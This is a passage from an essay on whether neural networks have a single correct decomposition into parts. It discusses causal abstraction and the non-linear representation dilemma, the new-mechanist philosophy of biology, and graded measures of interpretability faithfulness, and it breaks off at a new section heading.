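Setting B₁ to 0 requires a more complicated change in M*. In M, B₂ is still 0, so the output again changes to 1. In M*, the experimenter has to set D₁ to 0 and also replace the rule for D₂, so that D₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ differ and 0 otherwise. They do differ, so D₂ and the output are both 1. (For this case, Geiger and colleagues print the operation that sets B₁ to 1.) Every intervention on M has a counterpart in M*, so M* implements M if the definition permits this re-description.

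M and M* seem different under a simpler experiment. If the experimenter sets D₁ to 0 in M* and changes nothing else, the output stays at 0, because no other part of the circuit takes D₁ as input. M* would still solve the task without D₁, whereas the output of M depends on B₁. The experimenter can make M* behave like M only by rewriting the rule for D₂, and the new rule performs part of the computation that M would have performed without any rewriting.

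M* doesn't seem to carry out M's steps. But this assumes that the right way to test for a variable is to overwrite it and leave the other rules alone, which isn't part of the definition. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that M* implements M in a minimal sense. They think this meets resistance because people expect an implementation to provide a good explanation too.

### Any algorithm for any network that solves the task

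The problem is much worse if every invertible map is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
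3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads the network to give it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to assign each step of the algorithm to a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that swap in values produced by earlier swaps. The alignment map must be invertible and work on one layer at a time, but it is otherwise unrestricted.

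To see why the theorem holds, take a rival to M called R, which compares A₁ with A₃, compares A₂ with A₄, and then checks whether the two results are the same. When each input is 0 or 1, R always gives the same answer as M, but its intermediate steps are different. Suppose a network solves the task and meets the other assumptions.

By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input. The alignment map can re-describe the layer so that each new variable identifies the whole input by itself. Suppose the first variable stands for the algorithm's first comparison, the second stands for its second comparison, and the third is spare. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, all three variables encode 1101, which is enough to work out the value of any step in M or R.

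Swapping in the second variable from the input 1, 1, 1, 1 gives the three tags 1101, 1111 and 1101. No input produces this mixture in normal operation, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use. According to M, the first comparison (from 1101) and the second (from 1111) are both 1, so the answer should be 1. According to R, the first comparison is 0, because A₁ and A₃ differ in 1101, and the second is 1, so the answer should be 0.

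A researcher who favours M can choose a map that translates the mixture into activations that make the network output 1, while one who favours R can choose activations that make it output 0. The third assumption guarantees that both kinds of activations exist, and small changes to them don't change the output, so there are enough of them for every possible mixture. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Both researchers get a perfect causal score for the same unchanged network.

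The construction succeeds because the map contains the algorithm's prediction for every experiment. A perfect score therefore reveals little about how the network works, except that it solves the task and gives different inputs different internal states.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training. When they tested 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network, they also found that no two produced the same activations. The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, though this seems to be rare in practice. The proof also assumes numbers with unlimited precision. An activation stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so it can't carry a separate tag for every possible text. On a real computer, the construction could work only for a limited set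 of inputs, although researchers also test their explanations on limited sets.

Geiger and colleagues read the theorem partly as good news for anyone who wants to control a network, because it guarantees a way to do so using the variables of any chosen algorithm. They compare it to results showing that an agent which behaves in a certain way must have some corresponding internal structure. But this kind of control is easy to achieve. In the example, the researcher works out what M or R would answer and then writes in activations that produce that answer. This doesn't show which steps the network takes when nobody interferes, which is what a monist wants to know.

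### Alignment with untrained networks

A map could exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained different kinds of maps. The simplest maps only chose which neurons to use. Linear maps could also rotate a layer's axes, and non-linear maps were reversible neural networks with one or more layers. The researchers measured interchange intervention accuracy on examples held out from training.

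Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and learned to compare two pairs of objects with over 99% accuracy, with each object represented by four numbers. The apparent location of the algorithm's variables depended on the type of map. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs separately matched the first layer much more accurately than the third, which would suggest that the network makes its comparisons early. With non-linear maps, the same algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly.

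The researchers then tried networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy. Since the task has only two answers, guessing would give about 50%.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification, the name task from the GPT-2 circuit searches. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right name is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, including the two that failed to learn the task, and aligned it perfectly with untrained models.

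These untrained models break the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem does not explain the result. The likely explanation is that the map learned the task during its own training. It could extract the names and their order from the activations, then change the activations in whatever way produced the right name.

The experiments failed for one algorithm, which compares pairs by copying the first object and then computing the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. A non-linear map reached over 99% training accuracy with 1,000 examples but no more than 55% with 1.28 million, and the researchers concluded that the map was too small to store the necessary information. Maps for the other algorithms were learnable, even for networks that could not do the task. Geiger and colleagues cite the experiments as evidence that the theorem's maps are strikingly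 hard to learn, but the experiments show this only for the copying algorithm.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to permit only linear maps. These can rotate or stretch a layer's axes, but they can't store a separate response for each mixture of inputs. The Pythia results partly support this restriction. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers fitted the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, while linear maps came close only at the end. The linear maps' accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, which began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. A method that scores poorly before a model learns a task and well afterwards is probably measuring something about the model.

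How networks work also gives a reason for the restriction. A layer's weights can read a linear direction immediately, but if extracting a variable takes a complicated non-linear calculation, the next layer may not be able to use it.

But the later layers together can perform non-linear calculations, so the network could still use such a variable. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat lists of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the list in the vector's size. If the same symbol appeared twice, the vectors for both occurrences lay along one line, so no linear map could separate them. As far as Geiger and colleagues know, nobody has found a comparable non-linear variable in a large pretrained language model. If one exists, a researcher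 who allows only linear maps would miss it and might wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

Sutter and colleagues point to a circularity. Researchers want to use causal experiments to find out whether networks store information linearly, but the experiments are informative only if researchers already assume something about how networks store it. The results incline Sutter and colleagues towards the linear view, though they say they can't justify this formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the name task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

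A bigger difficulty for the monist is that linear maps include every rotation, so in the two-number layer they allow both the original numbers and their average and difference as variables. Restricting maps to linear ones may mean that not every algorithm fits every network, but it still leaves more than one that fits.

### Charging for complicated maps

Researchers could count a non-linear map's complexity against an explanation instead of banning such maps. In the Pythia experiments, maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training advanced, so the complexity needed for a perfect score fell as the model learned the task. A ban on non-linear maps would have hidden this useful information.

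Interpretability researchers have faced a similar choice before with probes, which are small models that learn to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a probe is powerful enough, it may learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, or using description length to combine the two. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never resolved and now arises for causal abstraction.

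A penalty for complexity also needs to cover the algorithm, not only the map. The simplest map changes nothing, and under it a network perfectly implements its own neuron-by-neuron computation. A researcher who minimised only the map's complexity would always arrive at this answer. Penalising both means deciding how to weigh the algorithm's complexity against the map's, and that comparison depends on the coding language, as any description length does.

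The circuits M and M* show that a simple re-description isn't necessarily a correct one. Recovering M from M* takes only one extra gate, which checks whether D₁ and D₂ are the same. Almost any penalty on complexity lenient enough to allow useful re-descriptions of a large network would allow this one too, yet it seems to give the wrong steps.

### Requiring the map to work on unseen inputs

The maps in the theorem's proof are extremely overfitted, since they specify a response for each mixture of known inputs. One could therefore require a map to predict the results of interventions on inputs not used to construct it. In another experiment on the name task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a different set. Accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

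This test was harder than the usual one. When the training and test sentences contained the same names, the maps for untrained models passed even though the sentences were new. So a monist who requires a map to succeed on unseen data must also say how different that data should be from the training data.

Geiger and colleagues accept the minimal definition of implementation but argue that an algorithm explains a system well only if it helps predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child uses circuit M, we would expect the child to be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows too, once the child can tell up from down. A failure with arrows would suggest that the variable we called "same" only meant "same face".

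For such predictions to succeed, the network has to feed new kinds of input into the same internal variables. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the variables are foreign to how the system works. They cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variations of a task, such as a price comparison in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They also note that people and neural networks both tend to favour compact solutions when they learn, and that some networks appear to replace memorised answers with general algorithms as they begin to generalise. If so, there is some reason to expect a compact algorithm that predicts well to resemble what the network learned.

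This gives the monist a stronger test than a causal score on familiar inputs. It also suggests a difference between M and M*, which agree on all 16 combinations of 0s and 1s. If we add a third symbol, a version of M needs comparisons for 9 possible pairs, while a version of M* that stores its answers in a table needs entries for 81 combinations. A system that had learned M* in that form would be more likely to fail on combinations it had not seen, so we would predict its behaviour wrongly if we thought it was running M.

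However, two descriptions can both generalise perfectly, as the rival descriptions of the two-number layer do. The test also requires a range of new situations, in which Geiger and colleagues include further training as well as new inputs. They say that the right restrictions on maps may depend on the kind of system and the task. How the network behaves in each situation is a fact about the network, but researchers choose which situations an explanation has to cover.

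### Using the network's own operations

A monist who wants the restriction to come from the network can give special status to the variables the network computes with. The strictest version of this rule allows interventions only on neurons. It rules out the re-description of M* as M, because setting D₁ by itself has no effect on the output. It also rules out the maps used to prove the theorem.

But this rule rejects too much. Researchers could not find the pair-comparing algorithm in a trained network by grouping neurons, and found it only after a rotation. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, maps that could only select neurons generally had the lowest accuracy. A monist who accepts the rule is left with the neuron-by-neuron description that most interpretability researchers were trying to improve on.

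A more flexible rule would allow a variable only if later parts of the network compute with it. For example, a direction in one layer's activations would count if some neuron in the next layer reads it. This rule still excludes M as a description of M*, because M* never checks whether D₁ and D₂ are the same. But the rule can allow some rotations, and even a non-linear variable if a later layer extracts it. The weights determine which variables qualify, so this restriction more plausibly comes from the network itself than the others do.

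When many neurons each read a slightly different mixture of directions, as we would expect under superposition, the investigator still has to decide how close a neuron's weights must come to a direction before the neuron counts as reading that direction. More variables can also satisfy the rule than an algorithm needs. Suppose the layer after our two numbers has four neurons, which read the first number, the second number, their sum and their difference. The network uses all four directions, so both the original pair of variables and the sum-and-difference pair qualify. Either pair is enough to reconstruct everything in the layer, and the weights don't determine which pair belongs to the algorithm.

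## Whether the parts depend on what is being explained

When a layer computes with four directions and an algorithm needs only two, a monist wants to know which two are the real variables. Many philosophers of science would call this question incomplete. They hold that a system has parts only in relation to a behaviour that someone wants to explain, and that explaining a different behaviour can require different parts. If this is true of neural networks, we can ask for a network's correct decomposition only after specifying the behaviour we want to explain.

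### Mechanisms for a behaviour

This view comes from the "new mechanists", philosophers who study how biologists and neuroscientists explain things. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) defines a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Its main example is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal on, and motor neurons make the muscles move the worm backwards. These cells are parts of the mechanism for backing up, while many other parts of the worm contribute nothing to it.

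Craver and colleagues conclude that there are mechanisms only for particular things the worm does, such as moving when touched, and no mechanism of the worm or even of its nervous system. On their account, a phenomenon has an input (the touch) and an output (the movement), and the parts are whatever lies on the causal paths between them. Even a stopped clock has parts in this sense only because we imagine it running and work out which pieces would contribute.

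### Parts that cut across each other

The monist can accept that different phenomena involve different parts if all the parts come from one master list, because the whole list could be the correct decomposition. Phenomena whose parts cut across each other are a greater threat. Biologists and philosophers were already discussing how to divide organisms in the early 1970s. Kauffman (1971), in *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them*, examined how biologists arrive at explanations in terms of parts. Wimsatt (1974), in *Complexity and Organization*, argued that organisms are so hard to characterise because several partial descriptions divide the same organism differently, and causes run between parts that belong to different descriptions.

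The fight-or-flight response is a possible example. *Parts as proxies* suggests that the response does not follow the boundaries between an animal's discrete structures and involves the body more globally. An anatomist would list the heart and lungs as separate parts, but someone explaining the response to danger might group some of what each organ does into a single unit and leave out the rest.

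Wimsatt later wrote that evolved systems in particular may need "alternative complementary decompositions", but he didn't mean that the parts are invented. In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) treats something as real if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways, a property he calls robustness. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.8%. He thinks that levels and perspectives, as well as objects, can be real by this standard. His view is harder for the monist to rebut than the view that parts are convenient fictions, because he can accept that nature has real divisions and still deny that there is only one set of them.

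Robustness depends on the methods being independent. Wimsatt gives the example of the mesosome, which biologists once took for a structure inside bacteria. It appeared under several methods of preparing cells, but its size and number varied with the method, and most biologists now regard it as damage caused by the preparation. He also notes that agreement between old and new IQ tests is weak evidence for either, since designers chose the new questions partly for their agreement with the old tests. Agreement between sparse autoencoders that share a training penalty is weak evidence for the same reason.

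### Craver's test and the quarter-neuron

In 2007, Craver proposed a test for whether something is part of a mechanism, known as mutual manipulability. According to Craver and colleagues, these conditions are together sufficient:

1. The candidate is a part of the system.
2. Some change to the candidate's activity changes the system's behaviour.
3. Some change to the system's behaviour changes the candidate's activity.

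For example, damaging a touch neuron should impair the worm's retreat, and touching its head should make the neuron fire. Interpretability researchers run similar tests when they ablate part of a network, or give it inputs that produce a behaviour and record which parts become active. The second and third conditions have to hold "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", so the test refers to what someone wants to know.

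Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that this test doesn't pick out the right parts even after someone has chosen a phenomenon. Her example is a neuron that releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels in the cell's membrane, which open in sequence and let charged particles in. She compares it with three flawed accounts of the same behaviour:

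| Account | What it describes | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | A slight tremor of the membrane that always accompanies the signal but has no effect on it | It confuses correlation with causation |
| Quarter-neurons | Four large chunks of the cell, each of which changes the state of the next | It divides the cell in the wrong places |
| Atoms | Every atom and its interactions | It is too detailed |

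An experiment could reveal the first error, because stopping the tremor would not stop the signal. But the quarter-neuron account is right about the causes. Changing the input to one chunk can make the neuron release its chemicals, damaging a chunk can change how the neuron responds, and stimulating the whole neuron changes what each chunk does. The chunks therefore pass Craver's test as easily as the channels do.

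Franklin-Hall finds that other proposed standards do no better. Robustness doesn't help, because no instrument detects where one part ends and another begins. An electron microscope image shows the density of matter in each region, and a scientist then divides it into parts. Requiring parts to have stable properties doesn't help either, because quarter-neurons keep the properties that matter for as long as the neuron works. Requiring the most stable parts would leave only the parts described by physics. Appealing to the parts scientists already accept would report their practice without explaining it. Franklin-Hall claims only that the new mechanists have not supplied a good principle, not that one is impossible.

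Arbitrary parts of a neural network can pass the test for belonging to a mechanism. Suppose someone cuts a 12-layer language model into four blocks of three layers. Changing any block can change the output, and changing the input can change what any block does, so all four blocks pass. The test is better at showing that something belongs to a mechanism than at showing how to divide the mechanism into parts.

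Passing the test also reveals little about what a part does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage the birds soon recover. The temporary silencing appears to upset other circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate disruption alone doesn't show what the region contributes to singing.

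### Judging decompositions by their uses

Williams and colleagues apply this philosophy to interpretability. They argue that no level of description is the only mechanistic one, and that the most important level depends largely on the researcher's goals. Controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception might each need a different decomposition. They would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention across these contexts, rather than by how closely they match a unique real structure. For example, when a larger autoencoder splits a feature into several narrower ones, the coarse and fine versions may suit different purposes, and neither has to be a failed attempt to find the one correct set of features.

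Hu and colleagues give compatible advice. They ask researchers to specify the behaviour precisely enough to determine what kind of organisation an explanation must capture, and then to check neighbouring levels. For instance, if a single neuron seems to account for a behaviour, researchers can test whether the wider population still carries out the relevant computation.

The standard that Williams and colleagues propose would still rule out the invented lookup table that adds up to a network's weights, because the table wrongly predicts what happens when someone removes its supposedly unused parts. But success at intervention is a weak requirement by itself, because unrestricted alignment maps let someone control a network through the variables of any algorithm that solves its task.

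The standard also allows for monism, since one decomposition could support better predictions and interventions than its rivals in every context. Williams and colleagues have reason to doubt that such a decomposition exists, but they argue mainly from other sciences' use of several levels of description. An example of a network in which two explanatory goals required incompatible parts would strengthen their case.

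### Descriptions at different levels

The monist has an easy first answer, which is that the descriptions are at different levels. A neuron's firing is one step in the worm's retreat, and the opening of channels in the neuron's membrane explains how it fires. These descriptions are compatible, so accepting both doesn't commit the monist to two rival mechanisms. A monist can agree with Williams and colleagues that neither level is more real and still hold that each level has only one correct set of parts.

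This answer works less well for parts that cut across each other, but it can handle some of them. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each responds to a different kind of text: French about sport, French about music, English about sport, or English about music. We would group the neurons by language to explain which language the model replies in, and by topic to explain the topic of its reply. Neither grouping fits inside the other, but both consist of the same four neurons, so the monist can treat the neurons as the parts and both groupings as summaries.

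The answer fails when two decompositions are not groupings of the same smaller parts. In the layer that passes on two numbers, the averaging part isn't a group of copying parts, and neither copying part is a group of the averaging and difference parts. The monist could break all these parts down into individual weights, but that leads back to the neuron-by-neuron description.

### The whole behaviour as the phenomenon

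The monist's second answer is to always explain the same phenomenon, namely everything the network does on every input. This is more plausible for networks than for worms, because a network's design determines which inputs it can receive and its weights determine the output for each one, whereas nobody could list everything a worm does. A network's complete table of inputs and outputs looks like an exception to Franklin-Hall's claim that the world doesn't determine which behaviour to explain, so we have to pick one.

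But such a table doesn't show how much each input matters. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context length of 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full-length inputs, nearly all of them gibberish. Methods that favor few active parts usually average over inputs. If every possible input counted equally, ordinary sentences would have almost no influence on the result, and these methods would look for the parts that best described the model's response to gibberish.

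Choosing the decomposition that needs only a few parts even in the worst case would avoid weighting the inputs, but many decompositions could tie. A string of a thousand unrelated words might use most of a model's mechanisms at once, however someone divides them. Decompositions tie in the same way in the two-number layer when both numbers vary freely.

A choice of weighting can also change the parts. Under the merging rule from Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, two equally common pieces of a network's weights form one component if they coincide more than about 62% of the time (with 1,024 components and α = 8). Suppose each piece is as common in computer code as in prose, but they coincide 90% of the time in code and 30% in prose. The result then depends on the mixture of text:

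| Share of code in the data | How often the pieces coincide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | Two components |
| 60% | 66% | One component |

The weights are identical in both rows. A monist could say the rows differ only in level of detail, since the single component contains both pieces. That reply doesn't work for the two-number layer, where different sets of parts suit different inputs and neither set can be formed by grouping parts of the other.

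The most natural weighting of inputs comes from the training data, because those data shaped the network's weights. However, developers often train a model first on a broad collection of text and then on a much smaller set of conversations, and it isn't obvious how much each stage should count. Also, if two networks trained on different data happened to end up with exactly the same weights, they would perform the same operations on every input, yet this weighting could give them different parts solely because of their training histories.

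Someone who uses the model only to summarise medical notes might also have good reason to weight the inputs differently than its developer does. The condition Craver and colleagues attach to their test allows this, because different requests for explanation can make different conditions relevant.

### A weaker monism

The monist can retreat to the weaker thesis that a network has at most one faithful decomposition for a stated phenomenon and a stated distribution of inputs. The parts would still be a matter of fact. Once someone has asked how a touch on the head makes the worm back up, which neurons lie between the touch and the movement is a fact about the worm. Likewise, the weaker thesis implies that two researchers who ask the same question about a network and weight its inputs identically can't both be right about incompatible parts. But if they choose different inputs, they might both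 be right, which the original thesis rules out.

However, stating the question doesn't guarantee a single answer. Franklin-Hall's four accounts all concern the same behaviour of the same neuron. Méloux and colleagues set out to explain the whole behaviour of their XOR networks and still found many explanations. The weaker thesis therefore still needs a criterion for choosing parts, as the original did.

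Differences in what is being explained can't account for every disagreement between interpretability tools. Two autoencoders trained on different text may be describing different phenomena, and a large dictionary may serve a different purpose from a small one. But Paulo and Belrose found that many features differed even between training runs that varied only in the random seed. These runs addressed the same question, so either at least one failed to find the right features or the question has more than one right answer.

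## Whether faithfulness comes in degrees

Two researchers who ask the same question about the same inputs may still accept different amounts of error. In the monist argument, faithfulness is all or nothing, but every decomposition of a language model discussed so far has some error once it is short enough to use. For instance, when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the roughly 205 subcomponents that their method identified at each position in a text, the model's predictions became noticeably worse. If only a perfect decomposition counts as faithful, "at most one decomposition is faithful" may be true of such a model just because none is. To say anything about the network's parts, the monist then has to claim that one decomposition is more faithful than all the others, which requires a single scale for ranking them.

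### Accounts that leave things out

The call for a graded notion of faithfulness came from natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithful explanations, which accurately reflect a model's reasoning, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. They noticed that researchers kept using counterexamples to show that methods were unfaithful. They expected this to continue because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked for definitions that would let researchers call a method faithful enough to be useful. Their suggestions include grading a method separately for each model and task, since it might work for film reviews but not for question answering, or for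 each region of the input space.

Their argument infers error too quickly from lost information. Suppose a network adds whole numbers, and someone describes it only in terms of odd and even. Two odd numbers give an even total, an odd and an even number give an odd total, and so on. This account leaves out nearly everything about the numbers, yet it is never wrong. An account that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding also loses information, but it can give wrong results. For 17 and 25 it gives 10 + 20 = 30, while the network's answer, 42, rounds down to 40.

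Whether a network has a short description of the first kind is therefore an empirical question. Small networks sometimes do, as the perfect circuits for XOR show. For larger systems, many researchers expect only approximations. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that this is generally the case in science. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly wrong about real gases but extremely useful for predicting and controlling them. Olah also thinks mechanistic faithfulness is "probably more of a spectrum than binary". Gauderis and colleagues build degrees into their definition, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations on a given distribution of data.

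### One account, several scores

Exact causal abstraction either holds or fails. Geiger and colleagues make it a matter of degree by adding a measure of how far apart two results are, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines these distances into one number. Their example is the account that rounds down to multiples of ten, which is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

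By comparison, a rival that adds 5 to every rounded total is always wrong, but never by more than 5.

| Account | Average error | Largest error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the rounded numbers | 4.5 | 10 | 55% |
| Add the rounded numbers, then add 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The original account has a smaller average error than the rival but a larger maximum error. The comparison also depends on how probable each input is. If every last digit is below 5, the original account makes no mistakes.

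Beckers and colleagues call a high-level model an α-approximate abstraction if its predictions about interventions are never off by more than α. When α = 0, the abstraction is exact. They leave the measure of distance open because it depends on the application. One researcher might care about errors in predicting people's height but not their gender, and another the reverse. They also point out that the worst case, which this definition measures, can be irrelevant. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody who sets a thermostat means this. They therefore offer alternatives that average over the likely ways of carrying out an intervention, or that measure the probability of a serious error and ignore small ones.

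Researchers also have to decide where to measure the error. Gauderis and colleagues ask for an explanation detailed enough to reconstruct each part of the model, not only its final output, to within a tolerance. Suppose one decomposition multiplies together 12 steps that are each 1% too high, and another multiplies together three steps that are each 3% too high. The 12-step decomposition is more accurate part by part, but its final answer is 12.7% too high, compared with 9.3% for the other. Gauderis and colleagues say the choice of measure makes faithfulness "relative rather than absolute".

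A monist can answer that some measures are better than others, and that one decomposition might score best on all of them. This could well happen when one candidate is much more accurate than its rivals, but it isn't guaranteed. When the measures rank the candidates differently, the monist needs a reason to prefer one measure.

### What a score of 70% could mean

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ask how to interpret a score of 70%. It could mean that the proposed algorithm is mostly right about the network, or that it is a completely misleading account that happens to predict 70% of the results.

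They studied a version of GPT-2 Small they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They tested several accounts of what each layer holds: one of the three numbers, the sum of two, or the total. Suppose a layer holds the sum of the first two numbers. If the model is working on 2 + 3 + 4 and the researchers replace that sum with the one from 5 + 1 + 7, the answer should change from 9 to 6 + 4 = 10.

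Up to the fourth layer, the accounts with separate numbers fitted well. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, every account except the one with the total was partly accurate, and their scores changed gradually from layer to layer. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that these layers hold different quantities for different inputs, so they combined accounts, using one for some inputs and another for the rest. This follows Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion to grade explanations by region of the input space.

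The account with the total scored perfectly in every layer because swapping in everything that determines the answer to 5 + 1 + 7 makes the network answer 13, whatever steps it uses. Pîslar and colleagues call this account the trivial model because it is perfectly accurate but leaves the network a black box. They measure the strength of a combined explanation by the share of inputs it explains without the trivial model. Requiring more accuracy generally leaves more inputs unexplained.

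On a second task, which involved logical formulas and had 64 inputs, no single account explained more than about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy. One combination of accounts explained 75% and another 88%. However, the researchers assigned inputs to accounts according to how well each account explained those same inputs, so adding a second account could not lower the share explained. A split chosen this way may not correspond to any real switch between strategies in the network.

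The result at the lenient end of the scale is more awkward for the monist. When the researchers required only 80% accuracy, every account of the logic task covered every input, whether alone or in combination, so several accounts met the standard. The strictest standard left part of the behaviour unexplained.

### Accuracy against the number of parts

Accuracy also competes with brevity. Suppose decomposition A has an error of 0.02 and 200 parts, while decomposition B has an error of 0.10 and 40 parts. One way to compare them is to charge c for each part:

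score = error + c × (number of parts)

A lower score is better. A scores 0.02 + 200c and B scores 0.10 + 40c, so they tie when 160c = 0.08, or c = 0.0005.

| c | Score of A | Score of B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.040 | 0.104 | A |
| 0.0005 | 0.120 | 0.120 | Tie |
| 0.001 | 0.220 | 0.140 | B |

Nothing in the network sets c, which is how much accuracy someone is willing to give up to have one part fewer. It is much like the exchange rate that approximate codes need. Setting a limit on the error instead, as Gauderis and colleagues do, still requires someone to choose the limit. With a limit of 0.05, only A qualifies. With a limit of 0.10, both qualify, and B is chosen because it is shorter.

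The comparison can eliminate most candidates and still leave more than one. A decomposition with an error of 0.10 and 200 parts scores worse than both A and B at any positive value of c. One with an error of 0.06 and 150 parts is more accurate than B and shorter than A, but it never has the best score either.

The formula also has a flaw that the monist must address. The undivided network counts as a single part with no error, so its score is just c, which beats A and B at all three values in the table. To avoid this, the formula has to penalize complicated parts more than simple ones, which requires a measure of complexity and another exchange rate.

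The monist's best reply is to separate brevity from faithfulness, as Olah does. A would then be the more faithful decomposition and B the more convenient one, whatever the value of c, because error would no longer be traded against length. But length was the only thing that counted against the undivided network, which would then be more faithful than A.

### How much robustness to demand

Researchers face a similar problem when they decide how hard to test a parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the most harmful ways to remove supposedly unimportant parts, because the invented lookup table can pass weaker tests. But they argue that an unlimited search would be too strict.

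Their reason comes from theoretical models with more circuits than neurons. Only a few circuits do useful work on a given input, but each idle one adds a little interference. Suppose the right output is 1, and 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001 at random. The contributions mostly cancel, leaving an error of around 0.1. Removing all the idle circuits does no harm. But if an adversary removes only the circuits with negative contributions, the remaining 5,000 or so add about 5 to the output. A description that listed only the working circuits would therefore fail the strictest test, although most researchers would accept it.

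Requiring too little robustness admits spurious parts, and requiring too much excludes good decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness they need before they can combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

When they evaluate a decomposition, they limit the adversary by making it use the same removals for every text in a batch. Removals that exploit the noise on one text should do little harm on the others, while a systematic flaw should affect many texts. They defend this restriction with an example from model editing. Someone who removes parts to erase a model's knowledge of biology wants the model to behave as before on other subjects. Those removals are very unlikely to exploit the noise on an unrelated text, and if they did, they would disrupt the model's behavior only on that text.

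The monist can use this. The more texts the adversary has to harm with one set of removals, the less it can gain from noise, so the natural version of the test would use the whole dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues say they might ideally do this, but it would take too much compute during training. Such a test would not depend on an arbitrary batch size, but it would still need a limit on how much damage to accept, because idle circuits do have some effect on the output.

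Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer for that limit. They suggest asking which removals people would realistically perform and on which inputs, and counting a decomposition as robust enough if those removals are unlikely to cause trouble. In a footnote, they accept that the idle circuits are somewhat involved in producing the output. They call a short description without these circuits "mostly mechanistically faithful", though not completely so, because it predicts almost every case that anyone would care about.

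Robustness is a sensible standard for engineers, but it makes faithfulness depend on what they plan to do with the model. Someone who wants to remove a few facts may accept a decomposition that isn't good enough for someone who wants to shrink the model by deleting thousands of parts at once. Requiring robustness can expose false parts, as it does with the lookup table, but it can't rank all the remaining decompositions until someone decides which failures matter.

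### One truth, described more or less well

A monist can accept all of this and point out that degrees of accuracy don't imply several truths. Two maps of a coastline may both contain errors, and one may suit sailors better than the other, but there is only one coastline. Similarly, A might be a detailed description and B a rough description of the same parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues have a proposal that fits this picture. Their current method mostly sorts subcomponents into those that matter on an input and those that don't, although their effects vary continuously. They suggest training a function to predict the point at which each subcomponent should drop out as the description gets shorter. A single decomposition could then give a rough description with a few subcomponents and more accurate ones as subcomponents are added, up to one that recovers the model's full performance.

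If B's 40 parts are all among A's 200, or if each is a group of A's parts, the monist can treat A and B as two settings of one decomposition. The value of c then determines only how much detail to report. This is a good answer when the parts fit together this way, which researchers can check. It fails if B's parts only partly overlap A's, and the errors and sizes of A and B don't rule that out. For instance, some latents in larger sparse autoencoders combine several latents from smaller ones, so the larger autoencoders don't just add latents.

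The comparison with maps also assumes what the monist needs to prove, that a network has definite parts for a decomposition to match. A map is more or less accurate about a coastline that has a definite position. A decomposition's error usually measures how well it reproduces the network's outputs or activations, which are also definite. A small error therefore shows that the decomposition is close to what the network computes, but not that its parts are close to the network's parts, or that the network has definite parts at all.

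### Whether rivals converge

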